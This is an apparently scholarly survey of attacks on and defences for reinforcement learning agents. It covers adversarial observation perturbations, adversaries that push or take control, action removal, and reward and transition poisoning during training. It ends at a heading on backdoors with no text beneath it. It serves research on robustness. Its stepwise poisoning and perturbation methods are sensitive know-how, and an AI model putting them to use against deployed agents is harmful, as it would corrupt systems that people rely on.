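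The chess program rarely gave contradictory evaluations of ordinary positions, but an adversarial search found significantly more contradictions. Checking for contradictions could also have helped with KataGo, which sometimes evaluated nearly identical positions very differently. However, this check misses errors that a program makes consistently. If KataGo had evaluated every doomed ring of stones as safe, comparing the rings would not have revealed the mistake. A contradiction also doesn't show that an opponent could bring about the position in a real game.

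### Unrealistic and unwinnable tests

Any agent will fail if the tester controls enough of its surroundings. Even the most careful self-driving car, for example, can't always avoid a driver who is trying to hit it. One remedy is to test the agent only in situations it should be able to handle. Uesato and colleagues took the humanoid's starting poses from the movements of another trained agent and left out any attempt in which that agent fell, so some agent had stayed on its feet from every pose they used.

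Adaptive stress testing relies on likelihood instead, which is only as accurate as the simulator's model of the world. The model of pilots' movements came from a large set of radar data, but the simulation assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. The likelihood scores are also hard to compare between encounters. Lee and colleagues describe one failure as very unlikely in practice because it combined an unusually fast turn with a fast descent, yet its score was about 12 times as high as the score of another failure they did not describe that way.

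Comparing the agent with a reference policy avoids this problem. If TiZero and the reference policy both lose from a hopeless football position, the regret is low and MADRID is unlikely to keep that position. But the comparison also hides any weakness the two share. A test of KataGo that used Leela Zero as the reference might have missed the ring attack, since both programs misjudge rings.

A failure's likelihood in ordinary use is the wrong criterion if someone may be trying to cause it. Large rings of stones in danger of capture are rare in ordinary Go games, so an estimate of KataGo's failure rate in such games would give them very little weight, but Pelrine could create one in almost every game. A developer whose agent faces both accidents and attackers needs to know how often it fails in ordinary use and, separately, how hard it is for an attacker to make it fail.

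## How do small changes to an agent's observations make it fail, and what protects it?

Unlike an opposing player, an attacker with access to an agent's input can change the data before it reaches the policy, without changing the environment. Huang, Papernot and colleagues tried this on agents that play Atari games from the screen image in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017).

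### Small changes to every pixel

They used the fast gradient sign method, which earlier researchers had developed to fool image classifiers:

change to the image = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, θ is the network's weights, and y is the list of probabilities the policy gives to the possible actions. J is low when the policy strongly favours its preferred action and rises as that action becomes less likely. For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether brightening or darkening it would raise J. The attacker moves every pixel in that direction by the same small amount ε, called the perturbation budget, which limits how far the attacker may alter the observation.

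The agents received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing each number by 0.001 makes a total change of about 28, as much as turning 28 pixels from black to white. The method chooses the direction of each change so that the effects on J add up instead of cancelling out. In many cases, changes of this size cut the agent's score by half or more.

Nobody could see such a change. An ordinary 8-bit image can't store it, because the image's brightness levels are about 0.004 apart. The attacker would therefore have to alter the numbers inside the agent's software. Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels harmed the agent's performance even more. In Pong, a bat-and-ball game, the most effective change of this kind was to draw a false ball below the real one.

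Calculating the gradient requires white-box access, meaning access to the policy's weights. But Huang and colleagues calculated changes to observations using one policy and applied them to another trained on the same game. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less about the victim's training, but it still lowered scores substantially in most games, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. Keeping the weights secret therefore gives limited protection if the attacker can train a similar agent.

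### Choosing when to attack

A classifier that mislabels one picture can still label the next one correctly. When an agent makes a mistake, it also changes the situation it faces next, so one error can lead to others. The attacker can also choose when to act. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a simple rule, which is to attack in state s when

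max π(b | s) − min π(b | s) ≥ β

The left side is the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions b, and β is a threshold. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far from the bat, because the agent's next move hardly matters, and it grows when the agent has to move to reach the ball. Across five Atari games, attacking at about 25% of the time steps did as much damage as attacking at every step.

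Lin and colleagues also lured agents towards states of the attacker's choosing. A network predicted the frames that different sequences of actions would produce, and a planner picked the sequence that ended closest to the target. The attacker altered the current image to make the agent take the first action in the plan, then planned again from the new state. In three of the five games, this worked more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It worked less well in the other two, where the network couldn't accurately predict the many randomly moving enemies. The targets were states that random play had reached, so the success rates don't show how easily an attacker could lure an agent into a particular harmful state.

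The timing rule doesn't plan ahead, so it can miss moments when a harmless-looking mistake would set up a serious one. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the general problem with an attacker that only stops the agent from taking its best action at each step. A stronger attacker would lead the agent into a trap step by step.

### The state-adversarial decision process

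*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models attacks on an agent's observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is s, the attacker shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s). The agent chooses its action based on ŝ, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

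If the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker can fold it into the rules of the environment, much as an opposing player can:

T′(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ π(b | ŝ) · T(s′ | s, b), summed over all the agent's actions b

The attacker's action is the false state it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding the strongest attack is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which the attacker can work on by running the agent, without access to its weights.

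The agent's side of the problem is harder because it has to work out the true state from falsified observations. When it instead plays a fixed opponent whose moves it can see, it also faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

A toy example from the 2020 paper has three states and two actions, and exactly one action in each state earns a point. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best ordinary policy has a value of 100. An attacker who can show any state as any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, reducing its value to 0. A policy that ignores its observations and flips a coin has a value of 50 with or without the attacker. Under attack, always choosing action 1 has a value of 100 from two of the starting states but 0 from the third. No policy without memory is best under attack from every starting state, so the designer has to decide which states matter most.

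### Training the attacker

In a second paper, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers with PPO and compared them with earlier methods. One victim was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns points for running forwards. The 111 numbers in Ant's observation were scaled to comparable ranges, and the attacker could change each scaled number by up to 0.15.

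| How the attacker chose the changes | Ant's average score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 5,687 |
| At random | 5,261 |
| To lower an estimate of the robot's future reward | 4,934 |
| To change the robot's action as much as possible | 1,759 |
| To lower a more robust estimate of future reward | 268 |
| With a trained attacker | −872 |

The strongest earlier attack stopped the robot from making much progress, while the trained attacker made it run backwards. Random changes of the same size had little effect, so testing an agent with random noise reveals very little about its worst-case performance.

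Training the attacker is harder when the observation is an image, because it has to learn which of thousands of pixels to change. PA-AD, a method by Sun and colleagues, splits this work between two components. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning how the victim's action probabilities should shift. An "actor" then uses the victim's gradients to find the image change that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so the director chooses 18 numbers instead of 28,224 pixel values. Unlike the attacker trained with PPO alone, PA-AD needs the victim's weights.

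Sun and colleagues prove that the director's best policy produces the strongest possible attack within the budget, although training may not find that policy. They report that PA-AD did more damage than earlier attacks in Atari games and on simulated robots. Defences tested only against those earlier attacks may therefore be weaker than their published scores indicate.

The improvements have since become smaller. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer to coordinate each change with the ones before it. The transformer looks back over several periods of different lengths, so it can combine an immediate disruption with a longer plan. It learns from recorded attacks and gives more weight to changes that did more damage than expected in a given state, so it can learn useful changes even from attacks that mostly failed. The paper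 reports that it outperforms earlier attacks trained on reward by about 3%. It also generates each change in a single pass through the network, which matters when the victim has to act quickly.

### Making the policy smoother

Training the agent on altered observations is the obvious defence, but it has had mixed results. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) reported early signs that it helped against the fast gradient sign method. But in the 2020 experiments with Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained with attacks at half of their steps scored only 174 without an attack, compared with 3,168 for an ordinary agent. The 2021 paper tested a similar defence that did much less harm to ordinary performance, with a score of 2,755. Under attack, however, the defended agent scored only 291, compared with 636 for an undefended one.

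Zhang and colleagues instead penalized the policy during training for reacting strongly to small changes in its input. Let D be the largest difference that a permitted false observation can make to the policy's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2020 paper proves that

loss of value under the strongest attack ≤ 2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R · D

where γ is the discount factor and R is the largest possible reward, ignoring its sign, in one step. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the right side is about 19,800 · D, while the agent can earn at most 100. The formula therefore promises nothing unless D is below about 0.005. It explains why reducing D should help, but few trained agents are likely to be smooth enough for the promise to be useful.

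To apply the penalty, the training algorithm has to estimate the most that a false observation can change the policy's output. It can search for the observation that causes the largest change, which is quick but may miss the worst one. Or it can use a convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds to calculate an upper limit on the change. That limit covers every permitted false observation but may be much higher than the largest change actually possible.

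A very smooth policy can also be a bad one, like the coin-flipping policy, which is perfectly smooth because it ignores its observations. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the penalty reduced how much score the robot lost under attack, but it also cut the robot's score without an attack from 7,117 to 3,632. In the 2020 paper, however, a humanoid's score without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624 with the penalty.

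### Training with an attacker, and with memory

Smoothness can't correct a policy that is fragile for other reasons. The 2021 paper shows this with an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. Its policy is a table rather than a neural network, so there are no erratic network outputs to smooth. An attacker that can report the agent's position as a neighbouring square still repeatedly sends it into a trap. A policy with a small memory, which could be in any of eight internal states, reached the target almost as well under attack as without one. Memory helps because a false position may look plausible on its own but not fit with where the agent just was and which way it moved.

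For larger problems, the researchers used alternating training, in which they updated the attacker while keeping the agent fixed, then did the reverse, and repeated. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, but with much shorter turns. Some agents also had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next.

The table gives Ant's average score without an attack and under the most damaging of hundreds of attackers. The researchers trained 21 agents with each method and reported results for the one with median robustness.

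| Training method | No attack | Worst attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5,687 | −872 |
| Memory only | 5,696 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| Alternating training | 4,894 | 33 |
| Alternating training with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| All three | 5,359 | 3,765 |

The combined method kept about 70% of the robot's score under attack and only slightly reduced its ordinary performance. It was also the most robust method on the other three robots, though Hopper kept only 54% of its score. On Ant, most of the improvement seems to have come from the smoothness penalty. On Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, alternating training with memory did slightly better than the penalty alone.

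### Planning for the worst case

A smoothness penalty discourages large changes in action everywhere, including where they would do no harm. An agent could instead estimate how much each mistake would cost. For a frozen policy, the worst-case value of a state satisfies this equation from the 2020 paper:

V(s) = min Σ π(b | ŝ) · Σ T(s′ | s, b) · [R(s, b, s′) + γ · V(s′)], the minimum being over all false states ŝ in B(s)

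The inner sum is over next states, and the outer sum is over actions. If the environment is small enough to list every state, applying the equation repeatedly to any initial guess leads to the correct values.

An agent can use such estimates to choose safer actions. Suppose a car navigating by GPS must choose between two routes. A shortcut beside a wall is worth 10 with accurate readings but −100 if an error steers the car into the wall. A wide road is worth 8, or 7 with the worst permitted error. An ordinary agent takes the shortcut, while one that gives enough weight to the worst case takes the wide road.

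In a large environment, a network has to estimate the worst-case values, and it may overestimate them for situations it has rarely encountered. The agent may then be more robust but have no guarantee of robustness.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget can alter a particular result. If a convex relaxation shows that an agent's preferred action stays the same for every permitted version of an image, an attacker can't change that decision. The 2020 paper counted how many decisions it could certify in four Atari games, with a budget of 1/255 per pixel, the smallest step in an 8-bit image. These are the results for agents trained with the smoothness penalty:

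| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Decisions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

Under attack, an undefended Pong agent's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. Every decision the defended agent made in the test games was certified, so no attack within the budget could have changed the results.

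In RoadRunner, more than half of the decisions had no certificate, yet the attack did no measurable damage. Failing to certify a decision doesn't show that an attacker can change it, because the calculation may overestimate the attack's effect. But the score isn't guaranteed either, because if an attacker changes one uncertified decision, the game can continue through frames that nobody has checked. Zhang and colleagues considered it impossible in most tasks to certify an agent's reward the way researchers certify a classifier's error rate.

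Randomised smoothing is another way to obtain certificates, and it works without analysing the network's internal calculations. The agent adds random noise to many copies of its observation, lets the policy choose an action for each, and takes the most common choice. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and one action wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half, that action stays the winner for any change whose total size is less than

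σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Total size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the limit is about 0.128. Changing all 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation by 0.001 has a total size of 0.168, so this certificate wouldn't cover the attack by Huang and colleagues. To cover it with the same σ, the winning action would need about 95% of the votes. More noise would also raise the limit, but the policy would have to play well from noisier images. Because the agent estimates p from a sample of votes, the certificate holds only with high probability.

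Smoothing can also give a lower limit on the average reward for a whole episode, if the budget applies to all the changes in the episode combined. Long episodes are difficult because a fixed budget spread evenly over 1,000 steps allows a change at each step of only about 1/32 of the total.

All these certificates apply only when the attacker's changes stay within the assumed budget. They don't show that the certified action was a good one, and they don't protect against an opponent who changes the true state, like the one that lay on the floor in front of the runner.

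### Adding stones to a Go position

Attackers can only add whole stones to a Go board, so they can't follow a gradient as they could when adjusting pixels slightly. In their two-move attack on KataGo at low search, Lan and colleagues (2022) looked for added stones that shouldn't change the best move. A position with 200 empty points has 39,800 ways to add one stone of each colour.

Wang and colleagues object that such an attacker could simply make KataGo resign. This is a convincing objection to the attack as a way to win games, but the experiment is still informative about KataGo's judgement because it shows that irrelevant stones can affect the program's choice.

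### Who could alter the input?

Jiang et al. consider it impractical in many real applications to intercept and modify an agent's input before the agent acts. He et al. argue that attackers can usually obtain an agent's observations and see its actions and rewards. But their attack also requires changing the observations, and an attacker who can read a data stream can't necessarily change it.

An attacker who has broken into a robot's software can probably also control its motors, and so has little need to make subtle changes to its camera images. Falsifying observations is more useful when the data come from outside the system, as with the medical questionnaire or GPS signals, which a radio transmitter can imitate without access to the vehicle's computer. In these cases, the small, uniform limit that most experiments place on changes to observations isn't very realistic. A GPS attacker may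 be able to shift the reported position a long way but can't alter the other sensors' readings, and false answers to a questionnaire only have to be believable.

Attackers might also alter physical objects. Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road could confuse a car's lane-following policy, and Lin and colleagues suggest something similar for traffic signs, but neither group tested this. A painted pattern would have to work from many distances and angles, and unlike a trained attacker's changes, it couldn't change in response to the car's actions.

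Small budgets are a better model of sensor error, which affects every robot, even without an attacker. But the strongest attacker is too pessimistic a model of sensor error, because real errors aren't chosen to make the robot fail. Ant ran backwards when an attacker chose the changes, but random changes of the same size lowered its score by only about 7%.

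## Can agents be trained to withstand the worst changes to their actions and surroundings?

A robot with perfect sensors can still fall if the floor is more slippery than in its simulator, a motor fails or someone pushes it. Unlike false observations, these disturbances change what the agent's actions do. The theory for handling them comes from research on planning, where the probabilities of an action's outcomes are usually estimated from limited data.

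### Robust Markov decision processes

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed probability for each possible next state. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, allow for errors in these probabilities. For each state s and action a, the designer specifies an uncertainty set P(s, a), which contains every distribution over next states that might be the true one. An imaginary adversary then picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. The best value the agent can guarantee satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

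V(s) = max min Σ p(s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)], the maximum being over actions a and the minimum over distributions p in P(s, a)

The sum is over next states s′. If every set contains just one distribution, the minimum drops out and the equation becomes the one for an ordinary Markov decision process.

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a risky one that gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. An ordinary agent takes the risk because the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the true probability could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the risky action's expected reward is only 4 in the worst case, so a robust agent chooses the safe action. On average, the robust agent gets 1 point less than the ordinary agent if the true probability is 0.6, 3 points less if it is 0.8, and 1 point more if it is 0.4.

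The range can come from data. If the risky action has paid off in 15 of 25 tries, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. After 60 successes in 100 tries, it narrows to about 0.50 to 0.70. The worst case is then worth slightly more than 5, and the robust agent takes the risk too.

The equation is practical to solve because it treats each state separately. This requires an assumption called rectangularity, meaning the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choices anywhere else. A computer can then work backwards from the end, solving a small worst-case problem at each step. Iyengar found that with uncertainty sets based on confidence intervals, this takes modestly more computation than ordinary planning.

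Rectangularity can make an agent too cautious. A drone might have to choose between a certain 5 points and a gamble for 10, once on its way out and once on its way back. The gamble succeeds with probability 0.8 in a tailwind and 0.4 in a headwind. The drone doesn't know which way the wind is blowing, but it will have a tailwind in one direction and a headwind in the other. Gambling both times is therefore worth an average of 8 + 4 = 12 points, while taking the certain points both times is worth 10. A rectangular model allows a headwind in both directions, which reduces the value of the two gambles to 8 points, so the robust drone takes the certain points.

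Dropping the assumption would fix this, but the worst case on the way back would depend on what the adversary chose on the way out, so the computer could no longer solve the problem one state at a time. Iyengar acknowledges that the assumption isn't always appropriate. He also shows that it does little harm in one common case, where the agent's policy stays the same over time and the only question is whether the adversary can change its choice on later visits to the same state.

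### Training against an adversary that pushes

These methods need a list of states and an uncertainty set for each, which nobody can write down for a walking robot. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sets with a second agent. They reasoned that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force that opposes motion wherever the robot touches the ground.

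In their method, RARL, the adversary can push the robot with limited force at places the designer chooses, such as a foot. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. The two take turns learning, as in the alternating training against false observations.

The adversary learned to push in ways that were hard to counter. In one task, a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole. When the cart was moving quickly and the pole was upright, the adversary pushed in the direction the cart was already going. The cart then had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. If the adversary had pushed the other way, the cart could have recovered by slowing down.

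Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task with each method. The table gives the average score of the best policy when nothing disturbed it.

| Task | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (the cart and pole) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,093 | 5,444 |
| Walker2d | 5,418 | 5,854 |
| Hopper | 3,614 | 3,590 |
| Swimmer | 358 | 354 |

The best policy improved by 7% to 8% on two tasks and hardly changed on the others. Averaged over all 50 policies, RARL did better on all four of the harder tasks, so it seems to make a bad training run less likely.

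The researchers then changed the robots' mass and the floor's friction, disturbances the robots had never trained with. Without retraining, RARL policies generally kept more of their score. They also did better against newly trained adversaries, but this is weaker evidence of general robustness because those adversaries pushed in the same places as the ones in training.

### Training against an adversary that takes control

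An adversary can also interfere with the agent's actions. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor studied two ways of doing this in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019). Both depend on a number α between 0 and 1. In the probabilistic version, the adversary chooses the action instead of the agent with probability α at each step, much as the attacker in the defence by Liu and colleagues controls an opponent only some of the time.

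In the noisy version, the adversary always has some influence, and the robot carries out a blend of the two actions:

action carried out = (1 − α) · agent's action + α · adversary's action

If α is 0.1 and the agent sets a motor to 1 while the adversary sets it to −1, the motor receives 0.8. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden shove and the noisy version to a constant force, such as extra weight.

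The probabilistic version is a special case of a rectangular robust Markov decision process, so the designer can define the uncertainty set by choosing one number, α. This version makes the agent avoid places where a single bad action would be disastrous. On a 20-step path beside a cliff, an adversary that takes control with probability α = 0.1 at each step has an 88% chance of doing so at least once, so a longer path away from the edge may be better.

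Tessler and colleagues prove that their method finds the best policy for the probabilistic version if the calculations are exact, but this guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks. They chose their settings on Hopper, using body masses that the robot hadn't trained with. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Small changes in settings could greatly change the results of the noisy version.

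The chosen settings also worked on most of the other robots, where both versions usually beat ordinary training, whether or not there were disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the task.

Some of the benefit probably comes from better exploration rather than from preparing for worst cases. On Hopper, the probabilistic version beat the ordinary method even without the random noise that normally makes an agent try new actions, because the adversary's interference had the same effect. Better exploration might also explain why RARL sometimes raised scores when nothing disturbed the robot.

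### When the adversary learns too well

An agent can't learn if its adversary is too strong. Pinto and colleagues warned that very large forces make training unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the agent from succeeding. Tessler and colleagues found that giving the adversary more training updates than the agent made the results worse. In theory, the order of training shouldn't matter in the probabilistic version.

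Later researchers treat this as a general problem with RARL. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Some methods add stability conditions from control theory, but they require more tuning and computation. Action-robust training limits the adversary by design, but it is less suited to lasting changes in the robot or its surroundings.

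Another approach changes how the agent and its adversary learn from each other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) replaces RARL's simultaneous game with one in which a leader anticipates the follower's response when choosing. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) describes an adversary that mixes its latest attacks with an average of its past ones, as in fictitious play. The paper reports that this method trains agents better than RARL does, without overfitting them to the adversary's disturbances.

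### Training for the average instead

In domain randomisation, the simulator sets mass, friction or other properties at random for each training run, and the agent learns to maximise its average score. Because there is no adversary, this avoids the instability of training two opponents together. It can still produce a sturdier policy than training in one fixed simulator, because a way of walking that works at only one level of friction will fail in many of the runs.

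An agent can perform well on average and still fail badly in rare conditions. Pinto and colleagues also point out that training for the average assumes the designer knows how likely each condition is. They aimed instead to improve the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, which lies between the overall average and the single worst case. A stronger adversary corresponds to a smaller fraction.

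The choice between 5 points and a gamble shows the difference. The table assumes the gamble's true probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

| What the agent maximizes | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole range (domain randomisation) | 6 | Gamble |
| Average over the worst half | 5 | Either |
| Average over the worst quarter | 4.5 | Play safe |
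| The worst case | 4 | Play safe |

A known drawback of the approach in the last row is that it can make agents too cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* offers a less conservative "soft-robust" objective alongside the worst-case one.

Another option is for the agent to minimize its largest possible regret, meaning how far its score could fall below that of the best choice. If the true probability is 0.4, gambling scores 1 point less than the best choice. If it is 0.8, playing safe scores 3 points less, so the agent gambles to avoid the larger regret.

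Agents may gain some robustness even when their training doesn't model disturbances. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* studies agents rewarded for keeping their actions varied. In one example, such an agent often gets around an obstacle that a conventionally trained agent almost always hits.

### Taking actions away

All these methods let the agent choose from its full set of actions, even if something then interferes. The May preprint *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) instead studies an attacker that removes legal actions before the agent chooses. A broken motor or a discontinued online service could have a similar effect.

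The main experiments used simplified poker games. The victim learned by self-play, then continued training while the attacker learned which action to remove in each situation. The attacker always left at least one action. In a version with ten cards and 389 situations for the victim to learn, a neural network trained with a form of fictitious play had these average results per hand:

| Condition | Result per hand |
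|---|---|
| No actions removed | −0.13 |
| Actions removed at random | −0.89 |
| Actions removed by the trained attacker | −1.89 |

The trained attacker did more than twice as much damage as random removal, and not just because it removed actions in more situations. In a smaller game with a simpler victim, Kujur made random removal affect exactly as many situations as the trained attacker did. The victim scored −1.03 under random removal and −2.32 under the trained attacker.

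Timing matters even more when an agent can work around a missing action. In a grid game where the victim has to reach a goal without being caught, always removing "up" did no harm because the victim found another route. But removing the most useful action at each position lowered the victim's average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

The attacker in the poker games could normally see the victim's private card. Without that information, it still did more damage than random removal. In the smaller game, the result was −1.71, compared with −2.30 when the attacker could see the card.

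More training didn't help the victim. In the smaller game, removing actions only during testing reduced its result from 0.05 to −0.58, but after further training with the actions missing, it fell to −2.65. The opponent was learning too, and could learn to exploit a player who wasn't able to raise or fold at the right moment. Even a perfect player would presumably lose money under such restrictions. Solving the restricted games exactly would show how much of the loss was avoidable.

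Kujur also reports that, in a tiny poker game, removing actions is four times as damaging as replacing them after the victim has chosen (results of −1.01 and −0.24). But the game has only two actions, so an attacker free to replace any choice could force the same moves as one that removes actions. The difference may come from how the two attackers trained, or from limits on what the replacing attacker could do.

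Two simple defences helped little. Randomly disabling actions during training improved the victim's result from −2.45 to −1.82, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. Training with a collection of lasting random restrictions gave −2.64. Kujur suggests protecting or duplicating the actions that matter most in important situations. All this evidence comes from one author's experiments on small games with at most five actions, so it may not extend to robots, whose motors have a continuous range of settings.

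### Does protection carry over to other disturbances?

Most of these defences have been shown to work only against disturbances similar to those in training. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training* (2020), for example, claims protection against "similar perturbations" to an agent's actions. RARL's results with changed mass and friction are encouraging because those disturbances were of a different kind from the ones in training.

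Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks, to allow broader comparisons. It can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions or environment, at random or with an adversary, at any stage of training or testing.

Random noise in the observations or actions quickly lowered the scores of conventionally trained agents on HalfCheetah. The drop was especially large when the noise appeared only after training. A language model that chose false observations for the robot Ant did more damage than random noise in the same range.

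Gu and colleagues also changed the environment to test four methods designed for robustness. One of them, OMPO, did much worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when its torso and foot lengths varied.

They compared the other three on a robot arm that had to open a door or lift an object. One of these, the alternating training that Zhang and colleagues had developed against false observations, was less robust than a method called RSC, whose scores stayed steady throughout training. But the test may have favoured RSC, which its developers designed for misleading correlations, because the door's distance varied with the height of its handle and the object's position varied with its colour.

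These experiments don't identify a method that works against every kind of disturbance. Gu and colleagues tested the four robust methods only on changes to the environment, and they didn't test RARL or action-robust training. Until someone tests every method against every kind of disturbance, a developer can't assume that an agent trained to withstand pushes will also cope with a failed motor.

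## How can an agent be corrupted while it is being trained?

An attacker who interferes with training can change the policy itself, instead of searching a finished one for mistakes. Some attackers want the agent to learn a particular policy, such as recommending one company's products. The developer may notice this, because the agent behaves oddly all the time. Others plant a backdoor. The agent then behaves normally unless a trigger appears, so ordinary tests find nothing wrong.

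### The smallest change to the rewards

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, attacked agents that learn from a fixed set of records. Each record lists a state, an action, the reward and the next state. In the simplest case, the agent averages the recorded rewards for each action in each state, estimates the transition probabilities by counting, and calculates the best policy. The attacker knows the data and the learning method, can change only the rewards, and wants to

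minimize the change in the rewards, subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here π† is the attacker's target policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π†. The margin ε makes the target policy clearly the best.

Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two options with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and the attacker wants the second to look better by 0.1. The attacker has to change the difference between the rewards by 0.5. Lowering the first reward by 0.25 and raising the second by 0.25 does this, giving 0.75 and 0.85. This keeps the largest single change as small as possible, at 0.25.

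An attacker who wants to minimize the total change would instead alter the records of the less common option. Suppose the data contain 100 records of the first option and 10 of the second. Lowering the first option's average by 0.5 takes a total change of 50, while raising the second's average by 0.5 takes only 5, all of which can go into one record. Actions that appear rarely in the data therefore take less total change to poison.

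For this kind of learner, Ma and colleagues prove that changing the rewards alone can produce any target policy. Finding the best changes is a convex problem, so standard software can solve it. They then attacked a simulated vehicle whose controller learned from 400 records, and made it drive to a different destination. Measured as the square root of the sum of squares, the changes came to 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards.

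### Attacking an agent as it learns

Many agents collect their own data, so the attacker has to alter each reward as it arrives. If the attacker shifts the rewards of both options, the agent will keep choosing the second one and the attacker will have to keep adding 0.25. Lowering the first option's reward by 0.5 and leaving the second alone requires fewer changes, because the agent rarely tries the first option once it settles on the second.

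In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) prove that the average cost of an environment-poisoning attack falls towards zero if the agent makes fewer and fewer bad choices as it learns. The attacker must know the environment's true rewards and transitions, but not the agent's learning algorithm.

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) also let the attacker see the agent's current estimates of how good each action is. Their main example is a row of five squares. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal at one end and loses 0.1 for each move. The attacker wants the agent to walk into the wall at the other end.

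A non-adaptive attacker chooses a fixed set of false rewards and waits for the agent to learn from them. This can be very slow, because the time an agent needs to try everything by random exploration can grow exponentially with the number of states. An adaptive attacker can see which of the agent's estimates it still needs to change. It uses the rewards to steer the agent to the states where those estimates apply, then changes each estimate just enough to reverse the agent's preference.

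The agent resisted a non-adaptive attack for an average of 9,430 steps out of 100,000 when the attacker could change each reward by up to 0.2, but it resisted an adaptive attack for about 30 steps when the limit was 1. The larger limit doesn't explain most of this difference, because it helped non-adaptive attacks only slightly.

Adaptive attacks can succeed faster than non-adaptive ones, but not with smaller changes. When changes were limited to 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better. The proof that they are faster applies only when the limit is high enough and the attacker cares about just a few states.

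Few outsiders could see an agent's estimates or know its environment exactly. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) therefore presents attacks that require no knowledge of the environment's dynamics or the learning algorithm. By altering the rewards at a small fraction of training steps, the attacks made agents trained with PPO and other standard algorithms learn poor policies. However, making an agent play badly is easier than making it follow a policy the attacker has chosen.

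### Changing what actions lead to

An attacker can also make an action look bad by changing what happens after it. Suppose the two options' values of 1.0 and 0.6 include future rewards, and one possible next state is worth 2 less than the others. If the attacker makes that state 25 percentage points more likely after the first option, the option's value falls by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The second option then looks better by 0.1, even though the rewards are unchanged.

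This doesn't always work. If the worst state were only 0.4 worse than the others, sending the agent there every time would just make the options equal. In a four-state example from Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker could always succeed by changing rewards, but not by changing transitions if it wanted a margin above 0.85. Still, transitions are sometimes easier to influence. In their example of an agent that manages a company's stock, the next state depends on supply and demand, which other traders can affect.

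### How a backdoor gets into a policy

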